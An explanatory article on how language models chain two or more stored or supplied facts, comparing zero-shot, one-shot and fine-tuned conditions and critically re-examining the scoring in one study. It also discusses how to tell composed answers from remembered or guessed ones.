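# Chaining facts from a prompt and chaining facts after fine-tuning: how the two differ and what each shows about a language model

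## Facts, paths and the ways to get a model to follow them

Some questions require joining several facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the composer of 'It Goes Like It Goes'?", a person can first recall that David Shire wrote the song's music, and then that his wife is the actress Didi Conn. Large language models often give the right name as well, but how they arrive at it is much less clear. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models such questions alone, with a worked example, with the needed facts written out, or after further training. *Thinking with Knowledge Graphs* (Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis, 2024), which uses the song as an example, compares several of these conditions.

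### Facts and paths

In this research, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (David Shire, spouse, Didi Conn). A knowledge graph is a collection of such facts. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, sets out several competing definitions, but the simplest is enough here: the graph's nodes are entities (people, songs, cities) and the labelled links between them are relations. Many of the test questions researchers use come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base of this kind.

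A path is a chain of facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. Each fact in the chain is one hop. In symbols, a two-hop path is

(e₁, r₁, e₂), (e₂, r₂, e₃)

where e₁ is the song, r₁ is "composer", e₂ is David Shire, r₂ is "spouse" and e₃ is Didi Conn. Shire occurs in both triples and holds them together, so e₂ has the name "bridge entity". The question never mentions Shire. It only describes him, as "the composer of 'It Goes Like It Goes'".

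Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write the same path as a function inside a function, r₂(r₁(e₁)), or spouse(composer(song)). This notation shows the order of the steps, since the outer function needs the inner function's value. It also assumes that each relation returns exactly one object, but a person can marry more than once. Shire's first marriage, to the actress Talia Shire, lasted from 1970 to 1980, which includes the year the song was released. A model that answered "Talia Shire" would have followed the path correctly but been marked wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only facts whose object is the sole or the best-known one. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, use thirty relations that have a single value, such as father or birth year.

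Every two-hop question contains two one-hop questions, here "Who composed 'It Goes Like It Goes'?" and "Who is David Shire's spouse?" Experimenters usually ask these separately, because a model that has no information about Shire will fail the two-hop question even if it can chain facts. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis mainly measure conditional accuracy, which is accuracy on the multi-hop questions for which the model also answered all the component one-hop questions correctly.

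### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. These states pass through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B). In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the states of later ones, and a second step transforms each state on its own. The network then uses the last token's final state to compute a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

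Each layer's computation depends on the weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Any facts about David Shire that a model can produce without help from the prompt come from its weights, and are called "stored facts" below. The weights do not change while the model is answering. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense when it generates text. The prompt shapes the hidden states only while it is present, and a new conversation starts without it.

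To answer a two-hop question at once, a model must do both lookups in the right order within the forward pass that produces the first token of the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a network that identifies John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" only around layer 20, while the fact about Lennon's wife is stored around layer 10. By the time the network has identified Lennon, the bridge entity, the pass is already beyond the layers where it could look up his wife.

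### Asking, showing and training

The standard terms for prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked example, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments. Each worked example is called a demonstration. For the song question, a demonstration might show that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, and why, but it would contain nothing about Shire or Conn. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, and Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from demonstrations or merely recognises one from its training.

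Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already had its general training (pretraining). The experimenter gives the model new examples, measures the probability it assigns to the desired text, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so much of the work on chaining facts uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. The method leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds to it a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x gives

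h = W₀x + BAx.

Training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard the separate matrices. LoRA is therefore a form of fine-tuning, because the change ends up in the weights and not in the prompt. Its capacity is limited, which matters when someone uses it to store a great many facts. In the experiments of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on datasets too large for the added matrices.

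Whether the model may write anything before it answers is a separate question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) called a series of intermediate steps that leads to the final answer a "chain of thought", and elicited such steps with demonstrations that contained them. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can elicit them without demonstrations. Once the model has written "The composer is David Shire", the bridge entity is part of the input for every later forward pass, so only a one-hop question remains.

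The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the model answers at once and any intermediate step stays in the hidden states. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way for a prompt that asks for a person's birth year without asking who the person in the middle is. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses it more broadly, to include architectures designed to do more of their work in hidden states. Latent hops still matter for models that write out their steps, because a model that can take two hops inside each written step could in principle reason twice as deep with the same amount of writing.

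Which of the two a prompt allows depends on the order of its text. In Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's demonstrations, the answer comes before the explanation. A model that copies this layout produces "Didi Conn" before it writes anything about Shire, so the explanation cannot have helped it reach the answer.

### What is supplied, and where

To answer the song question, a model needs the facts about Shire and a procedure for chaining them, which means finding the bridge entity and using it to look up the next fact. An experimenter can supply either the facts or the procedure, through either the prompt or the weights, which gives four cases.

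| | In the prompt | In the weights, by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Prompt: "David Shire composed 'It Goes Like It Goes'. Didi Conn is David Shire's spouse. Who is the spouse of the composer of 'It Goes Like It Goes'?" | Training texts, in separate documents: "David Shire composed 'It Goes Like It Goes'." and "Didi Conn is David Shire's spouse." Later prompt: the question alone. |
| **Procedure** | Prompt: "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'? Yoko Ono, because John Lennon performed it and Yoko Ono is John Lennon's spouse. Who is the spouse of the composer of 'It Goes Like It Goes'?" | Training texts: thousands of two-hop questions with their answers, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'? Yoko Ono", none of them about Shire or Conn. Later prompt: the question alone. |

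To answer correctly, a model must already contain whatever the experimenter leaves out. A bare zero-shot question supplies neither facts nor procedure, so both must come from pretraining. The demonstration in the lower left cell doesn't help if the model never learned who composed the song. In the top row, the model may have already learned the facts about Shire, in which case the experimenter has supplied nothing new. This is why many experiments use made-up entities. Balesni and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. In one condition, Detkov and colleagues took real chains from Wikidata and gave every entity an invented name.

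Common labels such as "in-context" can refer to more than one cell of the table. Yang and colleagues use "in-context reasoning" for the upper left cell, where the prompt states the information the model has to reason from. Brown and colleagues use "in-context learning" for conditioning a model on an instruction or on demonstrations, which for the song question is the lower left cell. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) applies the same term to prompts that contain an entire training set, facts included. A reader told only that a model "reasons well in context" cannot tell whether the prompt contained the facts about Shire or an example about Lennon.

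The term "fine-tuned reasoning" is just as ambiguous. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tunes models on new facts, such as a person's changed citizenship, and then asks who the head of state of that person's new country is. The training supplies the new fact, but the model must already be able to combine it with other facts. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis do nearly the opposite. They fine-tune on one-hop and two-hop questions, but in their first dataset no bridge entity occurs in both the training and the test questions, while about 99 per cent of the test questions use a pair of relations that also occurs in training. The model can therefore carry over mainly the procedure, such as going from "composer" to "spouse", and apply it to people it already knew. Because the two studies test different abilities, a poor result in one would not contradict a good result in the other.

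*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) offers good evidence that a model can learn facts separately from the procedure for retrieving them, even though both are stored in its weights, at least for single facts and small models. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented capitals. One copy saw only statements of the form "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B". Both copies then had identical training on new capitals, all in the form of statements. When asked for the new capitals in a list format that neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements got essentially none right and the other got 97.7 per cent. Training on the colon format with wrong capitals also taught a usable way of retrieving the right ones. Average accuracy over two unfamiliar formats was 68 per cent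 after this training, against about 1 per cent for the copy that had seen only statements. Retrieving one fact is simpler than chaining two, but the result makes it reasonable to treat the rows of the table as separate things that training can supply.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar separation. Fine-tuning on some subjects taught a model to infer from examples in the prompt which attribute to recall. The model could then do the same for subjects left out of the fine-tuning, whose attributes it had learned in pretraining.

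A single experiment can fill more than one cell of the table. Balesni and colleagues built 693 fictional chains and fine-tuned a model on the separate facts from all of them. For 450 chains, the training data also contained the two-hop questions with answers, which supplied a procedure. The test used the two-hop questions about the other 243. Fine-tuning therefore supplied both the facts and the procedure. Placing an experiment in the table requires comparing its training data with its test questions, because the name of the method doesn't show what fine-tuning supplied.

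To find out when a model chains facts best, a fair comparison should change either where the facts are stored or how the model is taught to chain them, but not both. We can compare stating the facts in the prompt with training them into the weights if the chaining procedure is the same in both cases. We can also compare a demonstration with two-hop training if the stored facts are the same. Comparing a prompt that states the facts with a model fine-tuned on other people's spouses changes both factors, so we learn little about the effect of prompting or fine-tuning alone.

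The other question is what a difference between conditions shows about the model. Suppose a model fails the question about the song, then succeeds after training on thousands of chains that never mention Shire or Conn. The model evidently had the facts already, but the training may have either brought out an existing ability to chain them (elicitation) or given the model a new one (teaching). The score would rise in both cases. Suppose instead that the model succeeds once the prompt states the two facts. It may have lacked one of them before, or it may have stored both and been unable to use them together. Even a correct answer to the bare question doesn't prove that the model chained the facts, because it could have taken a shortcut that never passes through David Shire, such as recalling a sentence from its pretraining text that mentions the song and Didi Conn together.

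## Zero-shot, one-shot and fine-tuned models on the same paths

In December 2024 Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same two-hop questions with no example, with one example, and after fine-tuning. On questions whose single hops it also answered correctly, the model scored 38.2 per cent with no example, up to 67.9 per cent with one, and up to 91.5 per cent after fine-tuning. On all the questions, it scored 16.3, 19.1 and 26.5 per cent. Fine-tuning gave the highest score on both measures, but only the 91.5 per cent figure suggests that the problem is nearly solved, so it matters how each figure is calculated.

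### How the comparison worked

Dataset 1 consists of two parts of a collection of 82,020 Wikidata questions that Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) published with *Hopping Too Late*. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis divided the collection into eight parts by bridge entity, so that all questions passing through David Shire, for instance, fall in the same part. They trained on one part (10,262 questions) and tested on another (10,255), so the training and test questions share no bridge entity. However, 10,130 of the test questions use a relation pair that occurs in training.

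They wrote each path in four formats. The text format states the two facts and then the combined one. JSON, a notation for storing data, lists David Shire under "composer" and Didi Conn under "spouse", but has no natural place for the step that joins them. The "static" Python format stores the same entries and adds one line of code to look up the composer and another to look up that person's spouse. The "dynamic" Python format defines a small program that can follow any number of relations in turn. The model only reads the code in the prompt or learns to write it, and never runs it.

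The demonstration in the paper's appendix is the song question, with the explanation, JSON or code after the answer. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each format, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. The training examples included the two-hop questions and one-hop questions about the first fact of each path. They then tested the tuned copies zero-shot. They lacked the computing power to tune the 70B version of Llama 3.1, so it appears only as an untuned comparison.

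Their main metric is conditional accuracy, p(h | h₁, h₂). It is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly (h), counting only those where it also gets both single hops right (h₁ and h₂).

The table gives their results for Dataset 1. The last column is recalculated as overall accuracy times 10,255, minus the number of questions on which the model got everything right.

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Both hops right | Both hops and two-hop answer right | Conditional accuracy | Two-hop answer right, at least one hop wrong (approx.) |
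|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, zero-shot | 16.3% | 1,593 | 604 | 38.2% | 1,070 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 33.9% | 2,594 | 1,979 | 76.3% | 1,500 |
| 8B, one-shot, text | 16.9% | 1,741 | 776 | 44.6% | 960 |
| 8B, one-shot, JSON | 7.8% | 1,347 | 352 | 26.1% | 450 |
| 8B, one-shot, static Python | 17.5% | 1,017 | 609 | 59.9% | 1,190 |
| 8B, one-shot, dynamic Python | 19.1% | 1,113 | 772 | 67.9% | 1,190 |
| 8B, tuned, text | 25.6% | 1,150 | 1,005 | 87.4% | 1,620 |
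| 8B, tuned, JSON | 20.8% | 651 | 569 | 87.4% | 1,560 |
| 8B, tuned, static Python | 26.2% | 1,195 | 1,093 | 91.5% | 1,590 |
| 8B, tuned, dynamic Python | 26.5% | 1,001 | 882 | 88.1% | 1,840 |

Two of the published conditional scores don't match the counts beside them. The zero-shot score should be 37.9 per cent (604 of 1,593), and the score for the dynamic Python demonstration should be 69.4 per cent (772 of 1,113). These corrections don't change the ranking.

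Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis stress that all four tuned 8B models beat the 70B model at latent reasoning, which is true of conditional accuracy. The 70B model has much higher overall accuracy, presumably because it knows more of the facts.

### A score whose denominator changes

Conditional accuracy is meant to remove the effect of missing knowledge, and it is a reasonable way to do so for a single model. It is less suitable for comparing models or prompts, because each is scored on a different set of questions. The untuned model got both hops right on 1,593 questions, and the tuned models did so on between 651 and 1,195. The scores of 38.2 and 91.5 per cent therefore come from different sets of questions.

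The model tuned on JSON shows how much this can matter. Its conditional accuracy was 87.4 per cent, more than twice the untuned model's, but it had everything right on 569 questions, compared with the untuned model's 604. The score rose because the failures fell from 989 to 82. A model would produce the same numbers if it kept most of its old successes, learned to chain nothing new, and stopped answering the single hops of the questions it used to fail.

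Selection can't fully explain the other three cases. The model tuned on static Python had everything right on 1,093 questions, so at least 489 of them are new successes, although some may be new only because the model now answers a single hop it used to miss. Overall accuracy, whose denominator stays at 10,255, also rose in all four tuned models, by between 4.5 and 10.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but much less than a jump from 38 to 91 per cent suggests.

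The same problem affects the demonstrations, where it is easier to see. A demonstration does not change the weights, so the model has the same stored facts whatever the format. But the number of questions with both hops right ranged from 1,017 with static Python to 1,741 with text. The count must therefore depend partly on how the model responds to the prompt, not only on its stored facts. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis do not say how they scored the single-hop answers, or whether the single-hop prompts also contained a demonstration. The changing counts suggest that the prompts did contain one.

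So the fall after fine-tuning has no clear explanation. Training may have damaged some stored facts, or the tuned models may have kept them but answered single-hop questions badly, since the one-hop training questions covered only the first fact of each path. Exact string matching would also reject a right answer in an unexpected form. A cleaner design would choose the questions once, for example those whose single hops the untuned model answers correctly under several wordings, and score every condition on that fixed set.

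### Right answers with a wrong hop

The untuned model's overall accuracy of 16.3 per cent means that it answered about 1,670 two-hop questions correctly. It also answered both single-hop questions correctly for only 604 of these. For the other 1,070 or so, nearly two thirds of its correct answers, it got wrong at least one of the single-hop questions on which the two-hop answer supposedly depends.

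Fine-tuning barely changed this. The model tuned on static Python gave about 2,690 correct answers, but for roughly 1,590 of them (59 per cent) it got at least one single hop wrong. For dynamic Python the share was 68 per cent. More than half of each model's gain over the untuned model also came on such questions. The static Python model gained about 1,015 correct answers, 489 of them on questions with both hops right. The dynamic Python model gained about 1,045, only 278 of them on questions with both hops right.

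A model that identifies the composer, David Shire, and then his wife, Didi Conn, needs both facts. If a model names Conn but can't name the composer when asked, either the single-hop test missed a fact the model has, or the model reached her name some other way. The counts don't show which. A test with one wording and one accepted answer will miss some facts, which may explain many of these cases.

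Guessing is also plausible, particularly after fine-tuning. Nearly all the test questions use a relation pair from the training data, so a tuned model could learn the common answers for each pair. If many training questions about the official language of someone's country have the answer "English", that answer will often be right for people the model has never heard of. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis do not report the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer for a relation pair. That baseline would be easy to compute and would show how much of the 26 per cent needs any knowledge of the person.

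Biran and colleagues had already tried to remove questions with such shortcuts. They deleted the first entity or the first relation from each question and dropped the question if the model still answered correctly. For Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model here, this left 71,569 of the 82,020 questions. The two slices in Dataset 1 each contain almost exactly an eighth of the full collection, so Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis seem not to have applied the filter.

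### A second dataset, a third hop and supplied facts

Dataset 2 comes from a different collection of Wikidata questions, which Xanh Ho and colleagues published in 2020. Only 1,907 of its 5,236 test questions (36 per cent) use a relation pair that occurs in training, so it is a harder test of whether the procedure carries over. However, 782 of its 3,650 test bridge entities occur in training, so fine-tuning may have supplied some of the needed facts along with the procedure.

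The conditions ranked in the same order. Overall accuracy was 1.85 per cent zero-shot, between 1.8 and 5.0 per cent with a demonstration, and between 10.0 and 12.3 per cent after fine-tuning. The untuned 70B model reached 10.7 per cent. Conditional accuracy rose from 21.5 per cent zero-shot to between 62.8 and 84.2 per cent after fine-tuning.

The number of questions with both hops right rose after fine-tuning, from 65 to between 218 and 261, whereas on Dataset 1 it fell. The shared entities may explain part of the rise, and the tuned models may also have learned the answer format that the scoring accepts. The conditional scores for the untuned model come from small samples. The zero-shot score is 14 right out of 65, which is compatible with a true rate between about 13 and 33 per cent, and the score with the JSON demonstration is 4 out of 23.

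Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis also extended some paths from Dataset 1 by a third fact, which gave 1,007 three-hop questions. The tuned models' training had included only one and two hops. Their overall accuracy was between 23.3 and 38.0 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the untuned 8B model and 42.6 per cent for the 70B model. On questions where a model got all three single hops right, the tuned models scored between 63.9 and 70.6 per cent, the untuned 8B model 50.0 per cent and the 70B model 80.4 per cent. So the tuned models' advantage over the 70B model, which was the most striking result for two hops, disappears at three.

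The three-hop gains may be evidence of a general procedure, but 973 of the 1,007 questions begin with a relation pair from the training data, and most of the pairs formed by the second and third relations also occur there. The untuned model did better on three hops (20.4 per cent) than on two (16.3 per cent), although three hops require one more fact. The three-hop questions must be easier in some other respect, perhaps because the last relation often leads to one of a few common answers. The paper gives no counts for this test, so readers cannot repeat the calculations above for it.

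When the prompt stated both hops of a Dataset 1 path, the untuned 8B model answered 88.6 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 16.3 per cent zero-shot. Most of its zero-shot failures therefore came from facts it lacked or couldn't use, not from an inability to follow two stated facts. Fine-tuning added little in this test. The models tuned on dynamic Python and JSON reached 96.4 and 92.3 per cent, while those tuned on text and static Python scored slightly below the untuned model, at 87.9 and 87.2 per cent.

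With only two facts in the prompt, a model can also do well by copying the last name it reads. Detkov and colleagues guarded against this by mixing 16 decoy chains into the prompt, and the newer models they tested still answered every two-hop question correctly. For Dataset 2, the context was the material supplied with the questions. The untuned 8B model scored only 10.9 per cent with it, and the tuned models scored between 44.7 and 59.2 per cent, so fine-tuning helped a great deal when the prompt was not just the two facts.

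### What else differed between the conditions

The comparison changed the amount of instruction as well as the method. The prompted model was given one worked example with one pair of relations, composer and spouse. The tuned models were trained on 10,262 two-hop examples covering 191 pairs, plus the one-hop examples. We therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning is a better way to teach a procedure or whether ten thousand examples are better than one. Testing a long prompt with several hundred examples, or fine-tuning on only a handful, would have helped to separate these explanations.

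The shared relation pairs make the comparison even more unequal. For nearly every Dataset 1 question, the tuned models had been trained on the same combination of relations, whereas the demonstration usually showed a different one. Dataset 2 contains many unseen pairs, so separate results for seen and unseen pairs could have shown how much this matters, but Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis do not report them.

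It is also not entirely clear when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The zero-shot prompt for Dataset 1, like the demonstrations, puts the answer before the explanation. But the prompt for Dataset 2 contains the instruction "generate explanation and provide answer", and with no demonstration to copy, a model that follows this order writes out the hops first. This can't explain the gains, since the zero-shot score was among the lowest, but the zero-shot condition was not purely a test of latent reasoning. The paper does not show a complete training response for the tuned models. If they learned to write the facts before the answer, their scores would partly measure chain of thought.

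Small differences in prompts can change a conclusion. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) corrects an initial comparison, which found that giving a model the relevant part of a knowledge graph hurt its answers at three and four hops, lowering the F1 score (a measure of answer quality between 0 and 1) by 0.34 at four. The prompts with the graph restricted the model to the facts provided, while the prompts without it allowed the model to answer from memory. When both sets of prompts carried the restriction, the harm at four hops disappeared, so the apparent failure to reason over the graph was mostly an effect of the instruction.

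### Text, JSON and Python

Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis conclude that Python is the best format for both demonstrations and fine-tuning, but the counts support a weaker claim. On Dataset 1, the model got both single hops and the two-hop answer right on 776 questions with the text demonstration and 772 with the dynamic Python demonstration. Conditional accuracy was higher with Python (67.9 per cent against 44.6) only because the model got both single hops right on 628 fewer questions, which made the denominator smaller. Overall accuracy was 2.2 points higher with Python, but that whole advantage came from questions where the model missed at least one single hop.

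After fine-tuning, overall accuracy on Dataset 1 was 25.6 per cent for text and 26.2 and 26.5 per cent for the two Python formats. With about 10,000 questions and no repeated training runs, differences this small could be chance. Dynamic Python led text by more on three-hop questions, by 7 points in overall accuracy, and on Dataset 2 with context, by 14.5 points. Learning to imitate a program that can follow any number of relations may help the model on longer paths, but with one training run per format this is a guess.

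JSON did clearly worse as a demonstration on Dataset 1, cutting overall accuracy to less than half of the zero-shot figure. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis suspect that structured data is foreign to how a language model reasons. However, the text and Python versions show how to join the two facts, while the JSON version only lists them, so the experiment changes both the notation and the content.

Other work gives little reason to think that JSON itself is the problem. In *KG-LLM-Bench*, Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025) put graphs of 200 facts into the prompt in five formats and asked seven models questions about them. Plain structured JSON had the highest average accuracy, 0.42, and two notations designed for linked data on the web had the lowest, 0.35 and 0.34. JSON was the best format for Llama 3.3 70B, but a simple list of facts was best for Llama 3.2 1B. In these prompts JSON supplied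 the facts and grouped those about each entity together, which helped with questions that involve counting. In Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's demonstrations it had to convey a procedure, which a list of data can't do well.

*OMNIA* (2026) had models judge whether single facts were true, presenting the facts both as sentences and as bare triples. Sentences improved accuracy by more than 5 per cent on one dataset, but triples did better on another. Rewriting a triple as a sentence can also change a model's verdict. One model rejected the claim that a member of the plant family Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree in triple form, but accepted it as a sentence.

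### Demonstrations for models that are already tuned

An experimenter can combine prompting and fine-tuning by giving a demonstration to a tuned model. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with Flan-T5-Large, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B in *Knowledge Graph Large Language Model (KG-LLM) for Link Prediction*. Unlike the song question, their prompt contains the whole path, of up to ten nodes, with numbers in place of names: one node has a certain relation with another, which has a relation with a third, and so on. The model must say whether the first node is connected with the last. No bridge entity is hidden, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can recall facts.

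They fine-tuned each model in two ways. The simple version paired the path and question with a short answer. The fuller version, which they call KG-LLM, added an instruction and a list of possible answers, and its training responses went through the path step by step before concluding. They tested both versions with and without one demonstration. On the yes-or-no task that the models had trained on, the fuller version did very well with a demonstration. Gemma, for example, reached an F1 score of 0.98 on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words. The demonstration did not always help the simple version. Flan-T5 gained nothing from it on the other graph, NELL-995, possibly because it made the prompt longer.

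The more informative test asked which relation connected two nodes, rather than whether they were connected. The models had not trained on the question of which relation it was. Accuracy on WN18RR was as follows.

| Model and training | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, simple | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Flan-T5-Large, fuller | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B, simple | 0.23 | 0.56 |
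| Llama 2 7B, fuller | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 7B, simple | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 7B, fuller | 0.36 | 0.76 |

One demonstration more than doubled accuracy in every row and made a bigger difference than the choice of training. The gains from the demonstration and from fuller training roughly add up. For Gemma, fuller training added 0.14 without a demonstration and 0.18 with one, while the demonstration added 0.36 after simple training and 0.40 after fuller training.

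The example may mainly have shown the models what kind of answer to give. Shu and colleagues observe that without it, the models tended to reply that there was no relation, as if still answering the old yes-or-no question. Because every model in the study had some fine-tuning, the experiment can show that an example helps a tuned model with a new question, but not whether the tuning itself helped.

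### The comparison on newer models

Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, repeated the zero-shot and one-shot conditions with eight small models, without fine-tuning. At each step the model received the links leading out of the current entity, chose one, and decided whether to stop. In the one-shot condition it was also given a complete solved path as a demonstration. On 1,504 questions over a graph of about 724,000 facts, the demonstration raised accuracy for six models and lowered it for two. Ministral 3 8B went from 76.1 to 89.4 per cent and Qwen3 8B from 68.1 to 82.4 per cent, but Granite 3.3 8B fell from 41.7 to 37.3 per cent. On a small graph of family relations, four of the eight models did worse with the demonstration.

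Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis used, was among those with mixed results. Its accuracy on the large graph rose from 25.7 to 35.1 per cent, but its paths came no closer to the correct ones. Hernandez and colleagues counted the links one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's path into the reference path, and the average went from 2.17 to 2.23. Here too, a model gave more right answers without following the intended path more closely. Recording the path provides direct evidence of this, while separate single-hop questions provide only indirect evidence.

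The kind of text used for fine-tuning appears to matter a great deal. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compared three 7B models untuned, after further training on plain text, after training on questions with answers, and with retrieved passages in the prompt. It tested them on a set of science questions and on more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, which were not covered in the models' pretraining data. Plain text brought only limited gains, while training on questions and answers gave the highest accuracy overall. This fits the idea that a model needs practice in answering as well as the facts, although a question with its answer can supply both.

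*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of what fine-tuning adds to a demonstration. It gave identical prompts to Qwen3-8B with and without a LoRA that had 65,537 trainable parameters and acted at a single layer. Each prompt contained a solved example, all the facts needed, and distractor chains that used the same relations. The facts concerned fictional people, places and works. With the LoRA, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 97.4 per cent on 500 questions of two to five hops, and from 23 to 88 per cent on six-hop questions, which were longer than any in training. Both versions were scored on the same questions, so the gain cannot come from a change in which questions were counted. However, the test covered only facts supplied in the prompt, while Dataset 1 was mainly about stored facts.

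They also trained a LoRA at the same layer of Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions that come with supporting paragraphs, which raised the model's score on the benchmark by 9.3 points. As a control, which Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis lacked, they trained the LoRA in the same way on one-hop questions and found no gain (−2.3 points, within the margin of error). Learning to give short answers in the right form was therefore not enough to improve the score. Llama 3.1 8B gained even more from MuSiQue training, going from 46.8 to 67.7 per cent with LoRA in every layer.

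Jin and colleagues tested the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning separately in one experiment. They used Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. The model had to follow short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and give the value of the last variable. Putting four solved programs in the prompt raised the share of exactly right answers on one-line programs from 3 to 100 per cent, so the model's earlier answers had evidently been in the wrong form. But the longest chain it could follow with 80 per cent accuracy stayed at 3.3 lines or fewer. After LoRA fine-tuning on such programs, the same model followed chains of at least 24 lines.

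## Composing an answer, remembering it or guessing it

Many of Llama 3.1 8B's correct two-hop answers in Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's test were to questions for which it had answered a single hop incorrectly, so it may have reached them without finding the bridge entity. To tell whether a model composed an answer, researchers need a definition of composition that excludes remembering and guessing, and tests that can detect when a model does either.

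### Four routes to the same name

In the notation r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃, a model composes its answer if it produces some representation of the bridge entity e₂ from e₁ and r₁, then uses that representation to find e₃ through r₂. The second condition matters because a model could represent David Shire while processing the song question and still reach "Didi Conn" without using that representation.

The model could have stored the answer to the whole question, perhaps from a quiz in its training text. It could associate the song directly with Didi Conn because the two names often occur together, without having stored how they are related. Or it could guess by giving a common answer to questions about composers' spouses, whatever the song is. These routes depend on different parts of the question, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

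| Route | What the answer depends on | Test | Result if the model takes this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The bridge entity, found from the song and "composer" | Change the stored composer to John Lennon | The answer changes to Yoko Ono |
| Remembered answer | The question as a whole | The same change | The answer stays Didi Conn |
| Direct association | The song | Search the training text for documents with both the song and Didi Conn | Such documents exist |
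| Guess | The relations | Delete the song from the question | The answer stays the same |

The test for guessing, which Biran and colleagues used as a filter, takes the least effort. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) apply it to a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They replace her name with "the person" and, separately, remove the description of the year. Dropping every question that the model still answers correctly is cautious, since the model may compose an answer to the full question that it would also have guessed.

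Searching the training text for documents that contain both names checks for direct associations and remembered answers at once, because any document that contains the whole question and its answer also contains both names. However, finding such a document shows only that the model could have used a shortcut, and it may still have composed the answer.

Changing the bridge fact is the most direct test of composition, but either result can mislead. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have stored the combined fact separately, and Yang and colleagues point out that editing a single hop won't update that stored fact. The edit may also have been too narrow. Jang and colleagues found that a model can learn a fact in one form and be unable to produce it in another, so an edited model might name Lennon when asked directly who composed the song but not use this fact to answer a longer question.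 If the answer does change, the model can compose with the new fact, but it may have answered the original question from memory.

A model can take a direct route to an answer without having memorized that particular input-answer pair. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B film titles and asked for the director's birth year. When the model was right, they usually found no sign of the director in its intermediate states. When they asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they did find the English opposite. The model may have learned a general mapping from films to birth years, although failing to detect the director doesn't prove that the model never represented the director.

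### Descriptions that work as names

Some questions take two hops in the knowledge graph but perhaps only one in the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of asking on what day of the month the 17th US president was born. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model may convert the phrase into a representation of him almost immediately, much as it assembles a surname from several tokens. It would then only have to look up his birthday. How far a description works as a name depends on how often it appeared in the model's training data, so the same question could take two hops for one model and one for another.

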